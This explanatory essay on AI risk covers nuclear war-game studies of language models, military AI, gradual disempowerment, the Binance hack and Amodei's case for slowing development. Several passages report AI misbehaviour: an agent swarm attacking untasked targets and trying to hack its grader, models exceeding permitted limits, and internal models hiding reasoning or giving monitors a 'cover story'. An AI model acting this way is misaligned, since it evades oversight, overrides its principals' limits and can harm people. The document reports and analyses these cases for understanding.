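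Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, though a losing model might fight less fiercely for a turn. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked on the 2024 experiment, had noticed something similar. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quotes her as saying.

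GPT-5.2's behavior varied more between games than that of the other two models. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of the time, because its opponents had learned to predict restraint and were unprepared. A safety tester who saw only the games without a deadline would have judged GPT-5.2 the most peaceful of the three.

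### The same question, five times

Two studies from August 2026 come closest to a later check on Payne's results, though both differ from Payne's in design. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 9,514 questions, made by varying the country involved and the wording in 151 short scenarios. Each model answered every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems. On crisis questions, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

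The models were much less aggressive than those in Payne's study. Each one recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers about crises, and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

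The most worrying result is that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would see a well-argued answer and no sign that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Rabanser and colleagues had found the same inconsistency in agents doing office work, where the stakes are lower, such as someone losing a refund.

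Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single move in a board game, in which their country had nuclear weapons and the enemy had none and couldn't retaliate. In one version their side was already certain to win, so a nuclear strike had almost no purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of 30 runs in English, but in none of 30 runs in Japanese. When Touchent kept the question in English and changed only the language in which the model had to reason, it launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

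GPT-5.2 took part in all of these experiments, so its results show how much depends on the set-up.

| Experiment | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | A long crisis against a nuclear-armed rival | Used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A crisis with a time limit | Used them in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question about a real country | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
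| Touchent | One move in a board game against a defenceless enemy | Launched in all 90 English runs |

### Were the models just writing thrillers?

Language models have learned from many stories about nuclear crises, and in thrillers a character usually tries to launch a nuclear weapon. The experiments may therefore show what kind of story a model writes rather than what it would advise in a real emergency. Touchent's study partly supports this objection. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes, but all nine took part in the board game.

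However, Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation, and the models still escalated. Armies also use hypothetical wars to make real plans. A staff officer who asks a model to compare options in an imagined invasion gives it much the same prompt as these researchers did, and the answer may end up in a real plan. A model could also mistake a real situation for an exercise, as Mythos 5 did when it treated real people as part of one. A military model that made this mistake in a crisis would give officers advice suited to a game.

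The blog post *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* objects that Payne's 21 games are too few, that no people played for comparison, and that merely listing nuclear strikes among the options makes them seem legitimate. The objection about the number of games is fair. Excluding games against itself, the evidence for GPT-5.2's transformation under deadlines comes from four games without a deadline and eight with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

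Payne answers the charge of steering by arguing that the Cold War background can't have determined the results, since all three models got the same background and behaved very differently. But the shared setup could still explain what the models had in common. Under Payne's rules, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won, so a player who made concessions was likely to lose. These rules may have pushed all three models towards nuclear weapons, whereas real leaders also have to think about the danger to their own cities.

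People also escalate. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were depended on whether they had to write out a discussion between players or just list the team's moves. Rivera and colleagues cite research in which people playing similar games were more cautious than the models in their own study. They also cite a finding from long before language models existed that heavily computerised war games were more likely to end in nuclear use. Making war abstract may contribute to escalation by both people and models.

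These experiments are good evidence that a model's advice about nuclear weapons can depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as the language it reasons in, but they are a poor guide to how often a model would push a real government towards war. The models tested are also at least several months behind the best models of late 2026.

### Why people go along with a machine

"No one’s handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT," Payne (2026) wrote in *Shall we play a game?*, but Payne did worry about models that support human strategists. How much this matters depends on how readily those strategists accept the models' output.

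Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, sometimes with suggestions from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most.

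The participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on whether they were right. Trained officers might be more careful, or they might be more used to following instructions on a screen. But if the pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course on AI could lead officers to trust it too much.

Soldiers acted on machines' mistakes before language models existed. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had very little time, accepted the identification and fired, killing both airmen.

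### A signature on the same evidence

Many proposals for military AI require a person to approve every serious decision. This helps if the person has time to think and information from sources other than the AI. During a nuclear alert, they may have neither. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and after the military has detected it and briefed the president, the president may have only a few minutes to decide.

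Suppose a warning model detects 99% of real attacks and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a day without an attack. Suppose also that a real attack comes on one day in a million. (These numbers are invented.) Over 100 million days, the model would detect 99 of the 100 attacks but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be genuine.

Now suppose an officer has to approve the response. The officer reads the model's summary, finds it convincing and approves it, but the chance that the attack is real is still 9%, because the summary came from the same data as the alarm. If a separate sensor with the same accuracy also showed an attack, the chance would rise to more than 99.9%. If it showed nothing, the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

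A real attack is more likely during a crisis. If the chance were one in a thousand on any given day, the same alarm would be right 99% of the time, assuming the model remained as accurate as before. But a crisis also brings unusual flights, exercises and jamming, which may have been rare in the model's training data. If false alarms became a hundred times more common, an alarm would be right only half the time.

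In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the launch. A language model might have helped by raising the same doubts. It might also have offered a fluent explanation of why an enemy would start with five missiles, which the Soviet computer couldn't do.

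### What armed forces use now

In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the American military was running an exercise to test five language models for planning. Rivera and colleagues quote a colonel involved, who thought the technology could be ready for use "in the very near term". At the time, the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta banned military use. Anthropic has since loosened its terms for national security work.

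Much of the current military use of AI is secret. According to press reports recounted in the blog post about Payne's study, US forces used Claude, through the data company Palantir, during the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The post gives no detail of what Claude did, which could have been anything from summarising documents to helping choose targets. Payne writes that armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support, and expects it to help choose targets.

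A dispute about permitted uses became public soon after the raid. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, wanted AI companies to accept any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree, and Anthropic refused. In early March the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days. Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) notes that this label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

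Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with different results. In August a judge in California found that the government's measures were "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge blocked the measures but left the military free to stop using Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Department had good grounds for keeping Claude out of its systems. Anthropic was considering what to do next, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

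A company can therefore refuse to let its model kill without a human decision, but the military can turn to a company with fewer objections. The dispute was also narrow, because Anthropic objected to Claude fighting by itself and to mass surveillance but had no general objection to Claude helping officers plan or analyse. Even if Anthropic had won completely, models could still have influenced what officers believed.

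### What governments have promised

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such joint statement by the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues count similar statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel.

These declarations are not treaties. Perry World House wrote in November 2026 that governments had still not formally committed to renouncing AI launch decisions. The wider system of nuclear agreements is also weakening. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without consensus.

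In September, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved". This is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". Bessent doesn't mention nuclear weapons in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

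A country could keep all of these promises and still let a model detect an attack, estimate how certain it is, list the possible responses and recommend one. A president would then choose from the list, so humans would formally be in control. Countries could partly address this by agreeing that no nuclear alert may rest on a model's output without confirmation from a separate system. But such an agreement would be hard to verify, because outsiders can count missile silos from a satellite but can't see whether a model wrote the summary on a general's desk.

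Perry World House is still fairly hopeful about an agreement. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years even though AI changes quickly. Because the models come from private companies, many of the methods for testing them are already public, and governments could refer to those methods without revealing secrets.

### Would a nuclear war end humanity?

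If the RAND team is right, some people would survive even a full nuclear war. Hunger would probably kill the most people. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than two billion after one between India and Pakistan.

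Those estimates depend on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which scientists dispute. In 2018 a team at the Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cause a nuclear winter. The death toll also depends on whether countries would keep trading food and how quickly farmers could change their crops.

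Even if five billion people died, around three billion would survive. Some would live in countries such as Australia and New Zealand, which are far from the likely targets and can grow more food than they need. Extinction therefore seems very unlikely. A nuclear war would be a far larger catastrophe than any in history, but it would be existential only if the survivors never recovered.

Survivors of a nuclear war would have books, tools and plenty of scrap metal, which the people who built the first civilisations did not. But the easiest deposits of coal and oil would be gone, and survivors might fight over what remained or face an epidemic without working hospitals. No society has had to recover from such a disaster, so the probability of permanent collapse is unknown. It is probably much lower than the probability of the war itself, but there is no good reason to put it at zero.

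A model that made such a war slightly more likely would therefore add to existential risk, though nobody can calculate by how much. The added risk also depends on how many warheads are available to fire. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and China and France are enlarging their arsenals.

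## Could people lose control by handing over ordinary decisions one by one?

Most decisions that people hand to language models are ordinary ones. A shop can let an agent reorder its stock, and a council can let one sort complaints, without putting anyone's life at risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that if people hand over enough decisions of this kind, humanity could still permanently lose control of its future, even if no AI ever tried to take it.

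Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more, is that these systems need people to do nearly all the work. A government that lets its population starve soon runs out of soldiers and taxpayers. People rarely notice this protection because they have never lived without it. If AI did the work, governments and companies could neglect people with much less harm to themselves.

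The outcome resembles Baum's gradual scenario, in which the economy becomes too automated for people to remove the machines. Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people might not stop the process before that point.

### Wages, taxes and soldiers

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. People can buy coffee because many others earn a living growing, shipping and brewing it, and they can pay for it because employers want their work too. If AI did most of the work, the money would go mainly to whoever owned the AI. Ordinary people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

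This could happen while people got richer. They might live well on shares or government payments while a growing part of the economy served other purposes, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse version, absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some can't afford necessities. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, describes a mild form of this competition. Electricity is usually less than a tenth of the cost of a data centre, so the owner can pay far more than the market price for it, and some consumers' bills have already more than doubled. (Carlini works at Anthropic, which needs a great deal of electricity itself.)

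States depend on people for taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil. Governments with oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they have less need to keep everyone else content. States also depend on people to enforce their orders. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Automated police and soldiers might not refuse such an order. If AI drafted and interpreted laws, they could also become so complicated that citizens would need AI to challenge them.

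The comparison with oil states isn't conclusive. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, probably because its democracy was already well established. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, and nobody knows how a democracy would fare if it didn't need them to.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state tried to protect people from an unhealthy economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them. The companies could also spend their profits on lobbying against the tax.

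People could lose control this way even if every agent did exactly what its owner asked, so making models obedient would not solve the problem. No single model has to be brilliant, because a company will use an agent that is good enough and cheaper than a person. But the argument assumes that AI systems together can eventually replace people in almost every kind of work, which is a much more demanding condition.

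### One firm, five years later

A hypothetical company imports kitchenware and employs 40 buyers at $75,000 a year each. When its rivals' AI agents start agreeing on prices with suppliers within minutes, the company lets an agent place orders of up to $500 and has a buyer approve anything larger. The buyers approve almost everything, but orders pile up while they do it, so the manager raises the limit. A year later an agent is shortlisting job applicants. Then agents begin negotiating contracts, mostly with the suppliers' agents. All of this works tolerably well. After five years the company has four buyers left, who together with the agents cost $600,000 a year, down from $3 million.

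Suppose the directors now want people to make these decisions again. The company's rivals have saved money too, and competition has forced them all to pass most of the savings on to customers, so the company makes a profit of only $3 million on sales of $100 million. Going back to 40 buyers would add $2.4 million a year to its costs and cut its profit by 80%. Recruiting and training 36 people, at half a year's pay each, would cost another $1.35 million, so the company would make a loss in the first year.

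The importer might also struggle to find the 36 people. Carlini doubts that companies will keep hiring junior engineers to have senior ones later, because companies don't get rewarded for good long-term plans. Kulveit and colleagues add that people won't spend years learning a job they expect AI to take. The importer's former buyers have moved on, nobody remembers why they dropped certain suppliers, and some suppliers no longer employ anyone who negotiates by phone.

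*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) discusses the general pattern, which economists call lock-in. A choice becomes hard to reverse because of money already spent, established routines and the need to fit in with everyone else, even if it was never the best one. Railway gauges are a standard example.

However, if every importer had to bring back its buyers at the same time, prices would need to rise by only about 2.4%, so the whole industry could afford a change that would cripple one company acting alone. A government could therefore reverse the handover when no single company can, as long as it still wanted to and could deal with foreign competitors that kept their agents.

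### How far has it gone?

As of late 2026, some AI agents can spend their users' money. In August, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched Agent OS, which lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on customers' accounts. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) points out that Agent OS has no built-in limit on losses, though users can set their own.

Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, though people there still decide what to work on. Governments seem to have handed over less. Members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help with their speeches, and in September 2025 Albania's prime minister named an AI system, Diella, as minister for public procurement. It is hard to tell from the title how many contracts the system decides.

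Most of this is delegated work that a person still has the right to reject, but that right can lose its value. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a "zone of indifference" in which people accept decisions without examining them, much as officers may trust a machine's advice too readily. They then keep only "nominal authority". The paper suggests making approval deliberately harder so that people have to think. This would probably help, but the kitchenware importer raised its spending limit because approvals were slowing it down.

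### What people let Claude decide for them

The best data on delegation in private life comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. AI models classified the conversations so that no researcher read them. On a test set, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

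"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. In some conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed they were the target of a conspiracy. In others, people asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, apparently sent them, and came back for more. A few later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

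| What the researchers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in a crisis | About 1 in 300 |

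These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the kind in the first row. The true rates of harm may be higher, since people who regret taking Claude's advice don't always come back to say so. Moderate or severe problems were possible in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

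The study supports the worry about gradual disempowerment less directly than its subject suggests. (Two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.) The study measures whether a conversation misleads a person or displaces their values. An agent that buys saucepans exactly as instructed does neither, so the importer could hand over all its purchasing without adding to these figures. Low rates in the study are therefore only weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, as high rates would have been for it.

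In conversations that users chose to rate, the potential for disempowerment seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though perhaps only because different people were giving ratings. Users also gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations where that potential was moderate or severe. If people like being told what to do, they may not object to losing control, and a company that trains its models on those ratings could make the problem worse.

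### The AI tool inside Binance

An AI system with access to a company's computers can also help whoever breaks in. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026, and The Jerusalem Post's *Binance* gives the exchange's account of how. In June an employee who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold customers' cryptocurrency, downloaded a program that the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the machine, but by then the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malicious code after an interview with a fictitious company.

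On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later they used one of those machines to start the theft and took 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. Binance got an alert and began to suspend withdrawals, but the hackers were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

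Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI was the only new element in the hack. The rest was a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he said. The hackers might well have reached the two developers without the AI tool, so it would be wrong to call this a theft by AI.

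It does show a risk of delegation that the importer's accounts would leave out. An internal assistant is useful because it can reach many systems, and a hacker who takes over one employee's computer may get the same reach. Giving every department an agent creates more of these openings. But Binance recovered. It froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets and said it was repaying every customer who had lost money. People still run the company, so even a loss this large is far from a loss of human control.

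### Can't people just take the decisions back?

People do sometimes remove a model that is already in use. In 2025 OpenAI removed a version of GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude is a weaker example, because the Pentagon could give the same work to another company's model. But when OpenAI retired GPT-4o altogether in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. At Binance, people had full authority to stop the withdrawals but still needed hours to do it.

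In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each change makes the next one easier, and hardly anybody fights back. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they underestimate resistance. History suggests that more people would resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. The people now at risk include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

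This is a good objection to any story in which society quietly becomes dependent on AI, but it is less clear that the resistance would win. The British government sent troops against the machine-breakers, and the machines stayed. Jedlička also expects "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and investments depend on AI, to defend it as a bloc. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt briefly, and they fear that AI surveillance would let a state stop one before it began.

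Institutions can trust an unreliable system for a long time if its mistakes mostly harm other people. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because faulty accounting software called Horizon showed money missing. Horizon wasn't AI, and the victims complained for years. Some people expect unreliable systems to lose their users' trust before they can do lasting damage. Carlini describes agents that got stuck on a task and deleted a company's live database, and a manager who has been through that will probably be more careful. But this check weakens as models improve, since a reliable agent gives people less reason to take decisions back.

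The law holds people responsible for their machines. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Responsibility is harder to settle when a user, an employer and a developer have all contributed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent held the user primarily responsible for the loss of human control through delegation, while another held the developer primarily responsible. Even clear liability may not keep people in charge, because a company can decide that paying occasional damages is cheaper than employing 36 buyers. Courts also need a victim and a wrongful act, and there may be neither when a society slowly stops making its own decisions.

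The most convincing objection is that a lasting loss of control would need far more capable systems. Even Claude Fable 5.2 falls short of professionals on most remote freelance projects. Employers and governments therefore still need people for most of what they do, so the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe remains mostly in place.

Present models can wear down people's ability to resist later ones. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each time an institution bypasses human judgement, it gets worse at exercising that judgement, until people still vote but lack the expertise to contest what AI decides. The paper is theoretical and concerns the world around 2049, so it can't show that this decline has begun. The importer's lack of junior buyers would be an early case of it.

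### What would make it permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as existential only if people lose both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. People can avoid this without supervising every decision, provided they can still change what the systems are for and replace them. A long failure to recover doesn't prove that the loss is permanent, because somebody would still have to explain why recovery had become impossible.

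They also divide the total risk in a way that shows how easily people can overlook this route:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids any permanent loss after a catastrophe. Someone who estimates only the chance of a disaster and the chance of recovering from it leaves out the last term, which covers a gradual handover.

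By this standard, lost skills are probably not enough. The importer could train new buyers in a year or two, and a country could train new judges and engineers in a generation, if painfully. For the loss to be permanent, something would have to stop people from trying. Automated police and armed forces could do that, whether they obeyed a few people or nobody. (If a few people were in charge, most of humanity would have lost control, but humanity as a whole would not have lost it to AI.)

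Even then, a country that had kept its own people in charge might help the others, so the loss would have to be worldwide to be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to be worldwide, because states that hold back will fall behind those that don't. Jedlička expects the United States, the European Union and China to diverge, since their laws and institutions already differ so much. Both predictions are guesses about decades of politics. If Jedlička is right, a permanent loss is much less likely, however much work agents do in any one country.

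A regime of that kind would also have to run its power stations and control its population without relying on people who might refuse, and current models can't do either.

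## How soon could the answer change, and what are the probability estimates worth?

Warnings about extinction are mostly about future models. Hardly anyone who gives these warnings thinks that the public models of late 2026 could run a country's power stations or kill its population. But during 2026 several prominent people began to expect those future models much sooner. In September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and gave a forecast in months.

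### Amodei's argument, step by step

The case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* goes roughly like this:

1. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been improving drastically faster, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI.
2. In the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.
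3. A swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable could have done catastrophic damage.
4. In 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, and the possible damage would keep growing from there.

Amodei concludes that companies should improve their models' abilities more slowly, so that safety work can keep up.

The first step has fairly good support. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which is consistent with it, though the estimate covers one company and mostly well-specified tasks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from two case studies in an August 2026 essay, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research" (listed in *At a glance*). Both claims can be true, because a model can save researchers a great deal of time without being able to choose a research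 question and pursue it alone.

The second step describes what happened correctly but doesn't specify the kind of misalignment. Amodei calls the swarm a "fanatically devoted collective", and the agents were devoted to doing well in a test. Anthropic's simulation of the break-in suggested a narrow fault in training rather than a desire for power. Such a fault could still lead agents to build a botnet if hijacked computers helped with the task.

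The third step is hard to deny as a hypothetical, since an equally reckless but more skilled model would do more harm. But it assumes that misalignment stays the same as ability grows, and results from 2026 tests are mixed on this. Mythos 5.2 used forbidden files and logins far less often than Mythos 5 did, whereas GPT-6 Astra exceeded its permitted limits more often than earlier OpenAI models. Even a falling rate of misbehavior may not reduce the number of incidents. If companies run ten times as many agents and each one misbehaves a tenth as often, the number stays the same.

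The fourth step is the weakest. Amodei offers it as a worry and gives no calculation behind the 6 to 12 months, which end between March and September 2027. Part of it is plausible, because the Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers from 2008 onwards and was still on some of them a decade later, despite an organised effort to remove it. Amodei has in mind more than ten times the damage of the 2017 NotPetya attack, which cost about $10 billion. Taking over the entire internet is much harder, because phones, banks and data centres run different software, and their owners would be using their own AI to help repair and disconnect machines.

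Humanity would recover even from that botnet, so the argument for existential risk depends on its last clause, in which ability keeps growing and nobody fixes the fault.

Some people suspect that such warnings are advertising. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that when another Anthropic employee warned of extinction that month, many saw it as either a blunder or "fear marketing" shortly before a stock-market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion. The suspicion is reasonable, since limits that bind every company could also protect the leading ones, but the argument could still be sound.

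Amodei's plan has three stages. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company. Anthropic has committed to this on its own. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because present models are capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways and researchers can learn from studying them.

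### What employees say about unreleased models

The next public models will probably resemble the ones that companies are testing internally now, so reports about the internal models are a clue to how soon the answer could change. In the main report, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills's sources described employees' fears that these models can't be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

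The sources' most worrying claim is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their written reasoning entirely or produced a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Researchers read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic's "low" risk rating depends heavily on models being unlikely to have strong covert abilities, so such concealment would matter a great deal if it is real and common.

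But all the sources are anonymous, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a journalist than people who aren't. The report includes no transcripts or failure rates. "Difficult to contain" could mean that a model often gets out of a badly built test environment, or something much worse. Mills also writes that internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

The companies' replies didn't contradict the sources. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. So there is good reason to believe the companies have a problem with these models, but little public evidence of how bad it is.

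### From a day's work to a year's

METR's time horizons give a more precise way to ask how soon. If the best horizon is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, the number of months until it reaches H hours is

3.6 × log₂(H/27)

Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take about 2.6 doublings, or 9.5 months, until early September 2027. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 6.2 doublings, or 22 months, until autumn 2028. These dates depend more on the doubling time than on the starting point.

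| Horizon now | Doubling time | Months to a working month | Months to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 3.6 months | 9.5 | 22 |
| 12 hours (low estimate) | 3.6 months | 14 | 27 |
| 62 hours (high estimate) | 3.6 months | 5 | 18 |
| 27 hours | 7 months | 18 | 43 |

When METR introduced the measure in early 2025, it estimated that the doubling time was seven months. If progress slowed back to that rate, the horizon would reach one working year in mid-2030 instead of 2028.

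Several things could slow the trend. Progress has depended on rapidly growing computing power, and companies may run short of money, chips or electricity. Developers may also be running out of easy gains on tasks that a computer can grade, and they could slow down on purpose, as Amodei proposes. But AI could also speed up the trend by doing AI research. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, models would reach tasks that take a person a working year in about 17 months.

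It would also become hard to tell whether the trend had continued, because to time a year-long task properly, METR would have to pay skilled people to work on it for a year. By then, the models would be several generations old.

Professional AI forecasters have repeatedly changed their minds. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The team behind it moved its forecasts later during 2025 and has since moved them sharply earlier. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that the team now expects AI to beat top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028, mainly because of METR's findings at Anthropic. These changes took place within eighteen months, and the forecasts could move later again.

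A 2,000-hour horizon would be astonishing, but the model would still fail half of year-long tasks. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 29 hours. If the risk instead falls during the task in the way Ord considered, that limit is under two hours. The tasks would also still be mostly software jobs with a clear goal and nobody working against the model. And being able to do a year of somebody's work doesn't give a model that person's authority. A brilliant new accountant can't empty the company's bank account without permission to make payments or a way around the controls.

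### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor build much of their case on this difference between ability and power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, and they see it as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. (Both also worked on the agent reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues.)

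*AI as Normal Technology* separates three stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model. Innovation turns it into a product. In adoption, people and organisations start to use the product and then slowly change how they work. Narayanan's slides of the same title use programming as an example. The language model came first, then code editors built on it, and then individuals began using those editors to make simple apps. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so years may pass between a jump in a model's test scores and a change in how a hospital or a bank works.

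dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, gives a clear account of where this leaves the risk of takeover. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will inevitably become a more powerful one, so they concentrate on making the system itself safe. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that assumption. A model gets power when people connect it to things and let it act, and institutions can decide not to. In their vision of the future, controlling AI becomes a growing part of most people's jobs.

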